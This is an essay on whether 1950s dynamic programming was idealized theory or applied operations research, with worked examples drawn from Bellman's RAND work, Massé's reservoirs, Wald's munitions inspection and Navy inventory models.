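# Was dynamic programming in the 1950s idealized theory or applied operations research?

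## What dynamic programming is, and the two descriptions of it

Dynamic programming is a method for solving problems that require a series of decisions, where each decision changes the situation the next one starts from. The solver works out the best continuation from every situation that could arise, usually starting with the last decision and working backward, instead of comparing complete plans. The American mathematician Richard Bellman (1920–1984) chose the name in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked for the US Air Force. "Programming" here means planning, not writing computer code. Over the next few years Bellman developed the method into a general theory.

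Economists, engineers and AI researchers use dynamic programming today, but accounts differ on what it was in the 1950s. Some describe it as an idealized theory of decision making that guided practice decades later. Others describe it as operations research, the use of mathematics to advise organisations on how to run their operations.

### State, policy and value function

The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment and are enough to choose what to do next. For a shop that reorders lamps every Monday, the state may be just the number of lamps on the shelf, since how they got there doesn't affect the order. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state, such as "with fewer than four lamps left, order ten". The value function gives the best total return, or the lowest total cost, obtainable from each state.

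The value of a state is the largest possible sum of the immediate return from a decision and the value of the state that decision leads to. If chance affects what happens next, the solver averages the values of the possible next states, weighting each by its probability. Mathematicians call such a relation a functional equation because its unknown is a function (here a table of values), not a single number. Textbooks now call this one the Bellman equation. Bellman derived it from his principle of optimality, which requires that, whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions be optimal for the state it leads to.

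The older approach was to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out the return from each and pick the largest. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, objected that this demands too much information. It is enough to have a rule that gives the right decision at each stage for whatever state the system is in, without knowing today what to do at the seventh stage. The objection is stronger when chance is involved, because a good seventh decision then depends on how the first six turned out.

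### A worked example

Suppose a manager has three units of some resource to share among three activities, A, B and C. Each activity gives a return that depends on how many units it receives.

| Activity | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

There is no sequence in this problem. The manager could settle all three amounts at once. Bellman (1956), in *Multi-Dimensional Maximization, Dynamic Programming and Economic Lot Size*, showed how to put one in: pretend that the manager supplies the activities one after another. The state is then a pair of numbers, the activities still to supply and the units still in hand. Write fₖ(x) for the best return from the last k activities with x units in hand, and gₖ(y) for the return when the activity next in line receives y units. Then

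fₖ(x) = the largest value of gₖ(y) + fₖ₋₁(x − y), for y from 0 to x.

Start at the end. If only C remains, the manager gives it everything, so the values for 0, 1, 2 and 3 units are 0, 6, 7 and 8. Now step back to B, with C still to come. With three units in hand there are four choices:

- nothing to B and three units to C: 0 + 8 = 8
- one to B and two to C: 1 + 7 = 8
- two to B and one to C: 9 + 6 = 15
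- three to B and none to C: 10 + 0 = 10

The best is 15. The same comparison for smaller amounts fills in the rest of the table.

| Units in hand | Best return from C alone | Best return from B and C | Units B should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 2 |

The manager considers A last, with all three units available. Giving A nothing yields 0 + 15 = 15; one unit yields 5 + 9 = 14; two yield 8 + 6 = 14; three yield 9 + 0 = 9. The highest return is 15, so A gets nothing. All three units remain for B and C, and the manager gives two to B and one to C.

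A manager who places one unit at a time, always where it adds most, does worse. The first unit goes to C for 6, the second to A for 5 and the third to A again for 3, which makes 14. B returns almost nothing on its first unit and a great deal on its second, so a manager who looks only one unit ahead never gives B the first. With only two units to share, the best split is one to A and one to C, for 11. When a third unit is available, it becomes worth taking A's unit away. In his memorandum, Bellman counts this kind of information among the method's advantages, since a planner usually wants to know how the best policy changes with the resources.

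The method saves no work on a problem this small. There are only ten ways to split three units, and the backward calculation took fourteen sums. The method saves work when there are many stages. Ten stages with ten choices at each give 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible sequences. If the system can be in any of 100 states at each stage, the recursion needs 10 × 100 × 10 evaluations, about 10,000. At a thousand evaluations a second, the recursion takes ten seconds, while checking every sequence takes nearly four months. Doubling the number of stages doubles the work of the recursion but raises the number of sequences to 10²⁰.

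Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1956), a short notice for applied mathematicians, described the gain as a reduction in the number of variables. Two decisions at each of ten stages make a problem in twenty variables, and a policy reduces it to problems in two. The method's weakness is that the number of states grows rapidly with the number of resources. A hundred levels of one resource give 100 states, but a hundred levels of each of three resources give a million. Bellman came to call this growth the curse of dimensionality. The examples in his lot-size memorandum involve at most three resources.

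### An idealized theory, or a planner's tool

An idealized theory describes what the best decision maker would do, whether or not anyone could do it. Much of Bellman's 1954 paper, an address to mathematicians, fits that description. Bellman let the state be any list of numbers within some region, the decisions any set of transformations of those numbers, even an infinite set, and the goal any function of the final state. For mathematical convenience, he also included processes with an unlimited number of stages, which he called fictitious. The decision maker in these equations knows exactly how the system responds to every action and what every state is worth.

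Researchers in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a system to act well, have inherited the theory in roughly this form. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes among the field's borrowed foundations the theorem that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that involves no randomness and stays the same over time, and the fact that dynamic programming can find it. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends, perhaps by chance, only on the present state and action. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat its modern methods as attempts to achieve much the same effect as dynamic programming with less computation and without a perfect model. Pedro Ortega's Cambridge thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*,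 presents Bellman's equations as the culmination of the classical theory of decision making by agents.

The dates seem to fit the description of dynamic programming as idealized theory. *RL and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) places exact dynamic programming in the 1950s and the first major successes of reinforcement learning, programs that played backgammon, in the 1990s. About forty years separate the theory from those successes, but this covers only the line of work that led to reinforcement learning. The timeline does not show what planners and engineers did with the method in between.

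The historian of economics Judy Klein makes the fullest case for describing dynamic programming as a planner's tool in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (2007). She argues that the needs of the American military steered Bellman towards problems of allocating scarce resources and influenced the form of his solutions. The Air Force wanted rules of action, which is what policies are in dynamic programming. Others had already worked out recursions of this kind for wartime and naval clients, and Bellman generalised them. Klein also finds that the limits of early digital computers shaped the theory itself, because the client had little use for a formulation that no machine could handle.

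Bellman's choice of subjects supports Klein. The examples at the start of the 1954 paper include production lines, the scheduling of patients at a clinic, the replacement of factory machinery, and stock policies for department stores and military establishments. *Applied Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1962) is a whole book on the numerical solution of optimization problems. In *Dynamic Programming*, Howard (1966) introduced the subject to managers as a technique for decisions such as how to invest this year's funds when the proceeds will be needed next year.

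Neither description fits all the evidence. Klein grants that mathematicians at RAND had more freedom to do abstract work than their wartime predecessors, and that the model sometimes came to matter more than what it modelled. A RAND anniversary volume says that RAND's work on linear and dynamic programming became the heart of operations research, but counts this among the developments that nobody could have predicted. Bellman's recollections also support both descriptions. In passages from his autobiography that Stuart Dreyfus excerpted in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), Bellman says he was drawn to dynamic programming by the good mathematical analysis he expected to find in it and by the many applications he could see. He also insists that theories must be judged by numbers. He published these recollections in 1984, some thirty years after the events.

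The choice of description matters beyond the history of mathematics because defenders of highly idealized theories of agents cite earlier theories that came before their uses. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends research that seeks a mathematical theory of agents, mainly to make advanced AI safe. Altair points out that the first general-purpose programming languages were devised before there were machines to run them, and that much of the theory of quantum computing came before quantum computers. Dynamic programming looks like a similar case, but it lends less support to a theory that nobody can run if Bellman was answering planners' questions and getting numerical results within a few years. A practical motive need not disqualify it as a precedent, since Altair's leading example is Alan Turing's theory of computation, and Altair thinks Turing wanted better computers all along.

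### Five tests

"Theoretical" and "applied" each bundle together several questions that can have different answers. Five narrower tests keep them apart.

- Origin: who posed the problem? Bellman (1956), in *On the Optimal Use of Guided Missiles*, studied how to divide missiles among a set of targets, which is a question from weapons planning.
- Aim: did the author want a general theory or an answer? A report that tells a depot how many spare engines to hold aims at an answer. A proof that every problem of a certain kind has a best policy aims at a theory.
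- Executability: could a machine finish the procedure in finite time? Fourteen sums settled the three-unit allocation, so it passes. A procedure that requires a check of every whole number does not.
- Computation: did anyone obtain numbers? The 15 in the worked example is such a number. The equation for fₖ(x), printed alone, is not.
- Use: did anyone act on the numbers? The Air Force needed eight years, according to Klein, before it could make full use of George Dantzig's method for linear programming, a kind of planning in which all costs and limits are proportional to quantities.

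Bellman's lot-size memorandum would probably look like operations research to someone who read only the first page, and like theory to someone who read only the last few. Bellman opens with a businessman's question, what to produce and in what quantity, and gives each product its costs for materials, machines and labour, plus a fixed charge for making any of it at all. This is a planner's problem in origin, although Bellman names no firm that asked. He remarks that an explicit solution may be possible but leaves out the details, because his main interest is the method. A digital computer could carry out the recursions, as Bellman notes, but the memorandum contains no computed case, so a manager would have had nothing to act on.

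### Intractable and incomputable

A procedure can be executable and still be useless. Bellman (1957), in *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, distinguished three things that mathematicians mean when they call a problem solved: a proof that a solution exists, an algorithm that would find it, and an algorithm that finds it accurately in a reasonable time. He was fully satisfied only with the third.

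His illustration was a set of 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns. Cramer's rule, a classical formula, gives the exact answer in terms of determinants, but a determinant of that size, expanded in the usual way, has 100! terms, a 158-digit number. A machine that added a trillion terms a second would need about 10¹⁴⁶ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The procedure is intractable, meaning that it can be carried out in principle but is too slow or too large for available machines. Elimination, the method that schools teach for two or three unknowns, solves the same system in a few hundred thousand multiplications. A better algorithm can therefore overcome intractability, as the recursion does when it replaces full listing, and so can a faster machine.

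No program can perform an incomputable task, however much time and memory it has. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop, though a program may still settle many individual cases. The phrase "given unlimited computing power" tends to blur the difference between incomputable tasks and those that are computable but need too much time or memory. *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's incomputable model of an intelligent agent, asks what rational behaviour would be if computation were no issue, and gives chess and Go as games in which perfect play would then be trivial. A large enough ordinary computer could in principle play perfect chess by working backwards from the final positions, as the manager did with three units, but no ordinary computer of any size could run AIXI exactly.

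## Reservoirs, inspection and stock control: sequential decisions before Bellman, 1939–1951

Others applied recursions to sequences of decisions before Bellman did. By the summer of 1950 they had done so for French hydroelectric dams, the inspection of American munitions and US Navy stores. In *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, Klein (2007) traces all three to wartime or Cold War clients who had to use scarce resources well without market prices to guide them.

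### Water or coal

Pierre Massé was an engineer who built and ran hydroelectric works in the Pyrenees. When France went to war with Germany in September 1939, coal ran short, and the managers of the electricity network had to burn as little of it as they could. Each month they chose between running water through the turbines to save coal and burning coal to keep the water for later, without knowing how much rain would fall or how much power customers would want. The choice was hardest at the end of summer. Three autumns in four were wet, so if the managers kept the reservoir full, water would probably spill over the dam. But if they drew it down and the autumn was dry, they risked a shortage.

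Massé concluded that releases had to follow a policy rather than a fixed schedule, with the month and the volume of water as the state. He sketched the procedure in a hydrological yearbook for 1940, published in 1943, and presented it in full to the statistical society of Paris as Massé (1944), *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique*.

His rule works at the margin, on one more unit of water. Let q be the month's release and Y the volume left at the end of the month. Write u(q) for the value of the last unit released, measured in coal saved, and v(Y) for the expected value of the last unit kept. If u(q) is larger than v(Y), the manager should release more; if it is smaller, less. At the best release

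u(q) = v(Y),

unless the reservoir is already full or empty and the manager has no room to adjust.

Invented figures for September show how the comparison works. Releasing one more unit of water through the turbines saves a tonne of coal. If the autumn is wet, the reservoir will overflow anyway and a unit kept is worth nothing. If the autumn is dry, which has a one-in-four chance, the unit prevents a power cut that does as much harm as burning three tonnes. A unit kept is then worth ¼ × 3 = 0.75 tonnes on average, so the manager should release it. If the power cut did as much harm as burning six tonnes, the unit would be worth 1.5 tonnes and the manager should keep it. Each remaining unit becomes more valuable as the reservoir falls, so at some level keeping a unit is worth as much as releasing it.

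v(Y) is hard to determine because the value of stored water depends on future decisions. Massé assumed a value for the water at some distant date and worked back month by month. In each month he averaged over the possible inflows, counting the extra unit at its value in the turbines if the manager would use it and at its value in the reservoir if the manager would keep it. In a later book he compared the extra unit to a thin layer of oil on the water, which may stay, go, or do some of each. The further back the calculation runs, the less the assumed final value matters. For the inflows he relied on colleagues in the industry, who had found that the logarithms of river flows roughly follow a bell curve and that one month's flow is correlated with the next.

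All this is dynamic programming in a slightly different form. Massé's v is the slope of the value function, which is enough to find the best release in this problem. In *Opprinnelsen til vannverdiberegningen* (Aam 2016), a history of such methods in Nordic power planning, the engineer Anders Gjelsvik judges Massé's recursion equal to Bellman's. Gjelsvik adds that Massé printed sample results but did not explain how he organised the calculation. Klein reproduces graphs that Massé used to handle a full or an empty reservoir.

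Massé's aims widened after 1940. His two-volume book of 1946 deals with reserves of every kind, and he wrote that its methods did not depend on the economic system. Girlich, in *A Study of some Early Investigations into Controlled Stochastic Processes*, credits the book with a general theory of managing natural resources and its own principle of optimality. Massé had therefore moved from a planner's question to a theory in about six years, without Bellman's work or a computer.

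### When to stop testing shells

Testing ammunition by firing it destroys it. During the Second World War the mathematician Abraham Wald, working in a group of statisticians that advised the US military, developed sequential analysis, a way to reach a decision with fewer tests. The usual plan fixed the number of tests in advance. Under Wald's method, the inspector decides after each test whether to accept the lot, reject it or test another item.

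Suppose that one shell in ten is a dud in a good lot and five in ten in a bad lot. After each test the inspector divides the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad by their probability if it is good. A dud multiplies this ratio by 5 (0.5/0.1), and a shell that fires multiplies it by 5/9 (0.5/0.9). He rejects the lot if the ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests another shell. In base-10 logarithms, each dud adds 0.70 and each shell that fires subtracts 0.26, so he only has to keep a running total. Mathematicians worked out the limits beforehand and, as Klein describes, put them into charts, tables and even the gears of a special adding machine.

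Wald's inspector follows a policy, but the procedure as described involves no backward calculation. In the summer of 1948, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statisticians David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick recast the problem to include one. Their 1949 paper, *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, specifies a loss to be minimised and a recursion that links each stage of testing to the next, as Klein explains.

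To illustrate the method with the shells, suppose that accepting a bad lot or rejecting a good one costs 100, and each test costs 5. Good and bad lots are equally common, and the inspector has time for at most two tests. The calculation begins with the second test.

- If the first shell was a dud, the chance that the lot is bad has risen from 1/2 to 5/6. Rejecting the lot now carries an expected loss of about 17. A second test is a waste, because the inspector would reject the lot whatever it showed. He should stop.
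- If the first shell fired, the chance that the lot is bad is 5/14, or about 36 per cent. Accepting it now carries an expected loss of 36. A second test could change his mind, and it brings the expected loss down to 24. Adding the price of the test makes 29, which is still less than 36. He should continue.

At the start, a verdict without any test has an expected loss of 50. The first test costs 5 and leads to the first case with probability 0.3 and to the second with probability 0.7. This gives a total expected loss of about 30.5, so the inspector should test.

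With no limit on the number of tests, the same reasoning gives a functional equation. If p is the chance that the lot is bad and L(p) the smallest expected loss,

L(p) = the smallest of 100p, 100(1 − p) and 5 + the expected value of L(p′),

where p′ is the chance after one more test. The three terms belong to accepting, rejecting and continuing. The state in this equation is a probability, a summary of what the inspector knows about the lot. Nothing about the shells themselves changes when he fires one of them.

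### The Navy's two bins

Klein cites an estimate that the US Navy stocked more than three million different items in the early 1950s. General Motors stocked about 120,000. In the summer of 1950 the Office of Naval Research, which paid for much of American academic science after the war, brought Arrow and the economist Jacob Marschak to a logistics conference at RAND. There, with the mathematician Theodore Harris, they wrote the paper that became *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951).

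They started from a rule that storekeepers already followed. In its simplest form, the storekeeper keeps two bins, draws from the first, and reorders when it is empty, so that the second covers demand until the delivery comes. The rule has two numbers, a maximum stock S and a reordering point s. The storekeeper orders nothing while the stock is above s, and orders enough to bring it up to S once it is at s or below. Businesses commonly used the rule, as did some military units. Klein recognises it in a 1939 speech in which General H. H. Arnold told aircraft manufacturers that the Army needed 3,000 planes for operations and 2,000 in reserve until the factories got going.

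Arrow and colleagues wanted the best values of S and s when demand is random. Let y be the stock before ordering, z the stock after it (S if the storekeeper orders, y if he doesn't) and x the demand in the coming period. Deliveries arrive at once. The expected cost from now on, L(y), is then

L(y) = K (if he orders) + cz + A × P(x > z) + α × the expected value of L(next stock).

The terms stand for the following:

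- K is the cost of placing an order, whatever its size.
- cz is the cost of storage, at c per unit held.
- A is the penalty for running out, a fixed sum however large the shortfall, and P(x > z) is the probability that demand exceeds the stock.
- α is a discount factor, slightly below 1, which makes later costs count for less. The next stock is z − x, or zero if demand exceeds the stock.

The purchase price is missing because they assumed each unit was worth to the agency exactly what it cost. They thought this acceptable for some non-profit agencies, but admitted that a more realistic assumption would need further mathematics.

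Suppose a ship's storeroom has room for three pumps. An order costs $19, storage costs $2 per pump per week, and running out costs $100. In a given week, the crew needs no pumps with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.4, two with probability 0.3 and three with probability 0.2. The storekeeper has been using S = 3 and s = 1, and he now has two pumps on the shelf. Should he order a third?

| Expected cost | Leave two pumps | Order a third |
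|---|---|---|
| Placing an order | $0 | $19 |
| Storage | $4 | $6 |
| Shortage penalty | $20 | $0 |
| This week | $24 | $25 |
| Next week, under the old rule | $24.90 | $22.70 |
| Both weeks | $48.90 | $47.70 |

He should wait if only this week's costs count. But the third pump makes it less likely that he will have to order next week, and ordering is cheaper over two weeks (the table leaves out discounting), so the old reordering point is too low.

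Because a stock-keeping agency has no final week to work backward from, Arrow and colleagues fixed S and s, solved the equation for L with a technique from renewal theory, and then looked for the pair with the lowest cost. They also treated the case without discounting, where the total cost grows without limit but the average cost per period approaches a figure that does not depend on the opening stock. For the pumps, that average is $23.10 a week if the storekeeper reorders at two and about $23.38 if he reorders at one.

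Their general formula is awkward, and they expected people to minimise it by numerical methods. Klein objects that they neither solved a sample problem nor explained which methods to use. This is fair for the dynamic model, although they did give one case that needs little more than a table of logarithms. If demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one unit per period (small demands common, large ones rare), then for a given gap D between S and s the best maximum stock is

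S = ln(A/c) − ln(1 + D) + D.

Arrow and colleagues stopped there, but one more minimisation also gives the gap, D = √(2K/c). If storage costs 1, an order 8 and a shortage 100, the gap is 4, the reordering point about 3 and the maximum stock about 7, values that could have been found with a slide rule in 1951.

The paper does give numbers for a simpler, single-period model. If demand follows a bell curve and the penalty for running out is 100 times the cost of buying and holding one more unit, the best stock runs out about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the penalty is only ten times that cost, the figure is 5 per cent. The paper suggests that managers could use such figures to check whether their guessed penalties were sensible.

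### Is the two-bin rule the best one?

Arrow and colleagues had assumed the form of the rule and that the storekeeper knows the probabilities of demand, and they listed both points as further work. The mathematicians Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz took up both under a Navy contract at Cornell University. Their two papers of 1952, both called *The Inventory Problem*, deal first with known and then with unknown distributions of demand, and consider ordering policies that are not limited to two bins. According to Klein, they also proved, in their work of 1952 and 1953, that a best two-bin policy exists and is unique. Whether two-bin policies were better than all others remained unsettled until 1960, when Herbert Scarf proved that they were for a broad class of costs. Bellman, Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross had meanwhile used a functional equation to derive the form of the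 best policy instead of assuming it.

In a 1955 paper that Aam quotes, the American researcher John Little treated a hydroelectric reservoir as a special case of the Cornell inventory problem. The random quantity in his reservoir was the water coming in, rather than the goods going out as in a shop.

Massé, who had started from the reservoir problem, played no part in this. A footnote to the inventory paper expresses regret that his work was discovered too late, and Massé had not known of Wald's work in 1944. According to Klein, Massé, Arrow and Marschak finally met at conferences in France in the early 1950s. In a 1957 address, Arrow credited Massé and Wald with the first explicit use of the principle of optimality, and Bellman with being the first to see how general the procedure was.

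### The five tests

| Work | Origin | Aim | Executable? | Numbers obtained? | Used at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massé, 1940–1946 | Coal shortage on the French network | A rule for operators, later a general theory | Yes, with volumes rounded to finitely many levels | Sample results | No evidence |
| Wald, wartime | Inspection of munitions | A procedure for inspectors | Yes | Yes, in charts and tables | Yes |
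| Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949 | Wald's wartime problem | A general theory | Yes, to any chosen accuracy | Klein mentions none | No evidence |
| Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951 | Navy stock control | The best numbers for an existing rule | Yes, to any chosen accuracy | Only for the one-period model | The rule yes, the formulas no evidence |
| Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1952 | Navy stock control | Theorems | Yes, with finitely many stock levels and periods | Klein mentions none | No evidence |

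The first column supports describing the method as a planner's tool, because every problem in it began with an organisation that had something to manage. The evidence in the second is mixed, since the Navy paid for theorems as readily as for rules, and Klein remarks that few officers or manufacturers could have understood the inventory papers. Arrow's own account of the 1951 paper, *The genesis of 'optimal inventory policy'* (2002), adds little detail. He calls the paper's origins simple, but warns that his memory is unclear and his records seem not to exist.

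The evidence is weakest on whether Massé's rule was used. He would have been well placed to introduce it, since he became a director of the nationalised company Électricité de France in 1946 and its deputy head in 1948. The company adopted its economists' ideas on pricing and investment to an unusual degree, but its engineers seem to have run at least some reservoirs differently. *L'utilisation des méthodes statistiques à l'Électricité de France* (Ferry, 1956) describes how they used forecasts of melting snow. On 1 March 1955 the Sept-Laux reservoir in the Alps held 6.9 million cubic metres, half its capacity. The forecast implied that operators could send 11 million cubic metres through the turbines by the end of August and still have a 90% chance of a full reservoir, and they emptied it by the end of April.

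Ferry does not mention Massé or the value of stored water. His engineers chose a safe probability and drew down the reservoir as far as that probability allowed. Arrow and colleagues had noted that stock controllers did the same, and that choosing a probability implies an unstated judgement about the cost of a shortage. Ferry was writing about forecasting, so the omission does not prove that nobody at the company compared marginal values. But Klein names no dam that operators ran by the rule in the 1940s, and Aam dates practical use of the method to the late 1950s, in Sweden.

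Evidence for the inventory formulas is no better. The two-bin rule was in use long before 1951, so a storekeeper could have followed it in 1953 without having heard of Arrow. In 1955 Edward Berman and Andrew Clark of RAND wrote a summary of the mathematical work for military readers and put practicality ahead of elegance, which suggests that the originals had not reached the people who ran the depots. The Navy still remained interested. Hamilton (1962), in *Analytic Solutions of the Arrow, Harris, and Marschak Dynamic Inventory Model*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, was still working out how to find the best S and s eleven years after the paper appeared.

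## RAND, bombing plans and the gold-mining equation, 1949–1952

In the summer of 1949, Bellman was a tenured associate professor at Stanford University with a growing interest in number theory, and was spending a second summer at RAND as a consultant. According to his recollections, excerpted by Dreyfus, he asked Ed Paxson, a RAND mathematician, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. Bellman took up the suggestion. Two years later he was working on plans for repeated atomic bombing raids, and an equation from that work became a standard example in his early papers.

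### An organisation paid to plan

RAND, short for "research and development", was the idea of General Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during the war and wanted scientists to plan years ahead of the weapons. It began in March 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company, under a contract with the Army Air Forces (Hounshell 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). In less than two years it had more than 200 professional staff, from aerodynamicists to psychologists. Douglas managers came to fear that this privileged link with a customer would hurt their chances of selling it aircraft, and in May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it a large interest-free loan, but most of its money still came from the Air Force. In the first half of 1949 the Mathematics Department received 12 per cent of the research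 budget, twice the share of economics.

RAND's researchers liked to describe it as a university without students, and they guarded their independence from the Air Force. They also had a large practical ambition. John Williams, who headed the Mathematics Department, argued that wartime scientists' success with small, isolated parts of warfare justified trying to tackle the whole of it. Their main method was systems analysis, which compared entire combinations of aircraft, weapons and tactics to find the best.

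Paxson led the first big systems analysis, on the strategic bombing of the Soviet Union. During the war he had served on the Applied Mathematics Panel, a government body that put mathematicians to work on military problems. The dates don't quite fit the idea that he steered Bellman straight to the bombing problem. Bellman spent the summer of 1949 on the theory of games with David Blackwell. Paxson's study assumed a single strike, so it was not a multistage problem in Bellman's sense. According to Klein, RAND redefined the problem as a campaign of several strikes only in 1951, in response to Air Force criticism. Edward Quade, Paxson's assistant, directed the comparison of bombers and attack plans that summer, when Bellman was back at RAND.

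### Two gold mines and a fragile machine

Bellman presented the problem publicly as a story about mining. Someone owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate machine. A trip to Anaconda succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the machine brings up a fixed fraction r of the gold still there and remains in working order. If it fails, the machine brings up nothing and breaks beyond repair. Bonanza has its own probability q and fraction s. The owner chooses a mine before each trip until the machine breaks, and wants the sequence of choices that brings up the most gold on average.

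This is odd as a mining problem. Real machines rarely destroy themselves without producing anything, and an owner with two gold mines could presumably buy a second machine. Klein explains these oddities by reading the problem as a disguised bombing plan, in which the machine is an expensive aircraft carrying an atomic bomb through anti-aircraft fire, the mines are two targets, and the gold is the damage that the bomber can still do to each. Bellman confirms this origin, recalling that the equation arose in multi-strike analysis.

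Quade's 1989 reminiscences, which Klein draws on, explain the details of the story. One atomic bomber could destroy a target that had once required a fleet, but a lone aircraft would attract all the defenders' fire. The analysts therefore considered sending empty bombers along as decoys. They gave no credit for a bomb that went down with its aircraft thirty miles short of the target, whatever damage it might do there. This corresponds to the story's rule that a failed trip brings up nothing.

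Bombs were scarce as well as bombers. Quade remembered that planners at first treated atomic weapons as free, until the Atomic Energy Commission insisted on a limit. Hounshell says that Paxson's bombing study ignored the shortage of fissile material, but Klein cites Paxson's 1950 definition of the problem, which starts from a fixed amount of it. Hounshell and Klein could both be right if the assumption changed between the study and the definition.

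The mining story leaves out the aircrew, who were part of the military problem. It counts the loss of the machine only as the loss of the gold it might have brought up later. RAND's other studies had the same gap. Klein reports that Air Force critics objected to analyses that left out airmen's lives or put a price on them.

### Where the probabilities came from

To use the equation, a planner needs values for p, q, r and s. Only two atomic bombs had been dropped in war, so planners could not get these values from experience. RAND had been trying to estimate such quantities since its first year. In 1946 it hired Bell Telephone Laboratories to calculate the chances that various bombers would escape anti-aircraft missiles. Its Evaluation of Military Worth Section estimated target damage and aircraft losses for different bombs, bombers, weather and terrain. The section built a machine that simulated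 bombing runs and a random-digit generator to supply the errors in those runs.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who advised RAND on computing and games, estimated that the calculations of bombing coverage would take at least 50 million multiplications. At ten seconds per multiplication, one person working full-time with a desk calculator would need about seventy years. Klein cites this estimate as a reason RAND decided to build its own computer, the JOHNNIAC, which was not running until 1953. By 1950 Paxson's group had used other machines to calculate expected results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers.

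Klein concludes that the probabilities and returns for Bellman's equation were readily available, and they were certainly easier to get at RAND than they would have been in a university. But Paxson's group had calculated its figures for a single strike, and Hounshell describes the assumptions behind them as highly flawed. Neither historian reports anyone putting figures from the bombing study into the gold-mining equation and obtaining a plan of attack.

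### The equation and its rule

The state consists of two numbers, the gold x left in Anaconda and the gold y left in Bonanza. Let f(x, y) be the most gold that the owner can expect to bring up from that state before the machine breaks. A successful trip to Anaconda yields rx and leaves (1 − r)x in the mine, so

f(x, y) = the larger of

- p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)], for a trip to Anaconda
- q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)], for a trip to Bonanza.

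*A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations* (Bellman and Lehman, 1953) derives a simple formula for the best policy by swapping the order of two trips, although f itself generally has no simple formula.

Take two plans that are identical except for their first two trips. The second trip takes place only if the machine survives the first, so the expected yields of those two trips are

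- Anaconda first: prx + p × qsy
- Bonanza first: qsy + q × prx.

After both trips, the two plans have left the same gold in the ground. The machine is also equally likely to be working, with probability pq, so everything that follows is worth the same and drops out of the comparison. Anaconda should come first if prx(1 − q) is larger than qsy(1 − p), which is the same as

prx/(1 − p) > qsy/(1 − q).

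For each of the two mines, the owner divides the expected gain from a trip by the probability of losing the machine on it, then sends the machine to the mine with the higher ratio.

Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units of gold, with p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, and Bonanza holds 200, with q = 0.6 and s = 0.5. The expected gain from the first trip is 40 at Anaconda and 60 at Bonanza. Dividing each gain by the chance of losing the machine gives 40/0.2 = 200 for Anaconda and 60/0.4 = 150 for Bonanza, so the machine should go to Anaconda first. The first two trips then yield 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88 on average, against 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 84 in the other order. Bonanza has more gold, but going there first doubles the risk of losing the machine before it can mine Anaconda.

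As long as the machine survives, the choices run as follows.

| Trip | Gold in Anaconda | Gold in Bonanza | Anaconda's ratio | Bonanza's ratio | Go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 150 | Anaconda |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 150 | Bonanza |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 | Anaconda |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 75 | Bonanza |

The machine alternates between the mines for as long as it lasts. The policy is to go to Anaconda whenever Bonanza holds less than 2⅔ times as much gold. The value function f follows from this policy. If the machine survives the first two trips, which has probability 0.48, both mines hold half of what they did, so the rest of the process is worth half as much as the whole. So f = 88 + 0.48 × ½f, which gives about 115.8 of the 300 units in the ground. An owner who always went for the larger immediate gain would get about 110.5.

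The swap settles only the order of two neighbouring trips. It doesn't rule out a best plan that opens with a long run of trips to Bonanza even when the ratios favour Anaconda. Bellman and Lehman rule this out by noting that each trip to Bonanza shrinks its stock, so the ratios then favour Anaconda even more. The run can't continue for ever in a best plan, because Bonanza would be almost empty while Anaconda lay untouched. At some point, then, a trip to Bonanza comes just before a trip to Anaconda, and swapping those two improves the plan, so it was not the best.

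Their proof also covers cases where the machine returns safely with nothing, like a bomber that misses its target and gets home, and cases with any number of separate mines. In every case the owner compares expected gain with the probability that the trip ends the process.

A limit on the number of trips can change the answer. If the machine has only one trip, its survival is worth nothing, and the owner should choose Bonanza for its expected gain of 60. With just two trips, the best plan starts at Anaconda. Planners of a single strike and planners of a campaign could therefore choose different first targets from the same figures, so RAND's change of problem in 1951 involved more than scale.

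Bellman's 1954 address gives the rule with the wrong denominators, 1 − r and 1 − s. They replace the risk to the machine with the fraction of gold left behind, and in the example they give ratios of 80 and 120, which would send the machine to Bonanza first. The same error is in the typescript that Bellman issued at RAND in July 1954, so the journal's printers did not introduce it. Bellman (1955) repeats it in *Some Aspects of the Theory of Dynamic Programming*. But his description in words, that the ratio compares expected gain with expected loss, agrees with the correct version.

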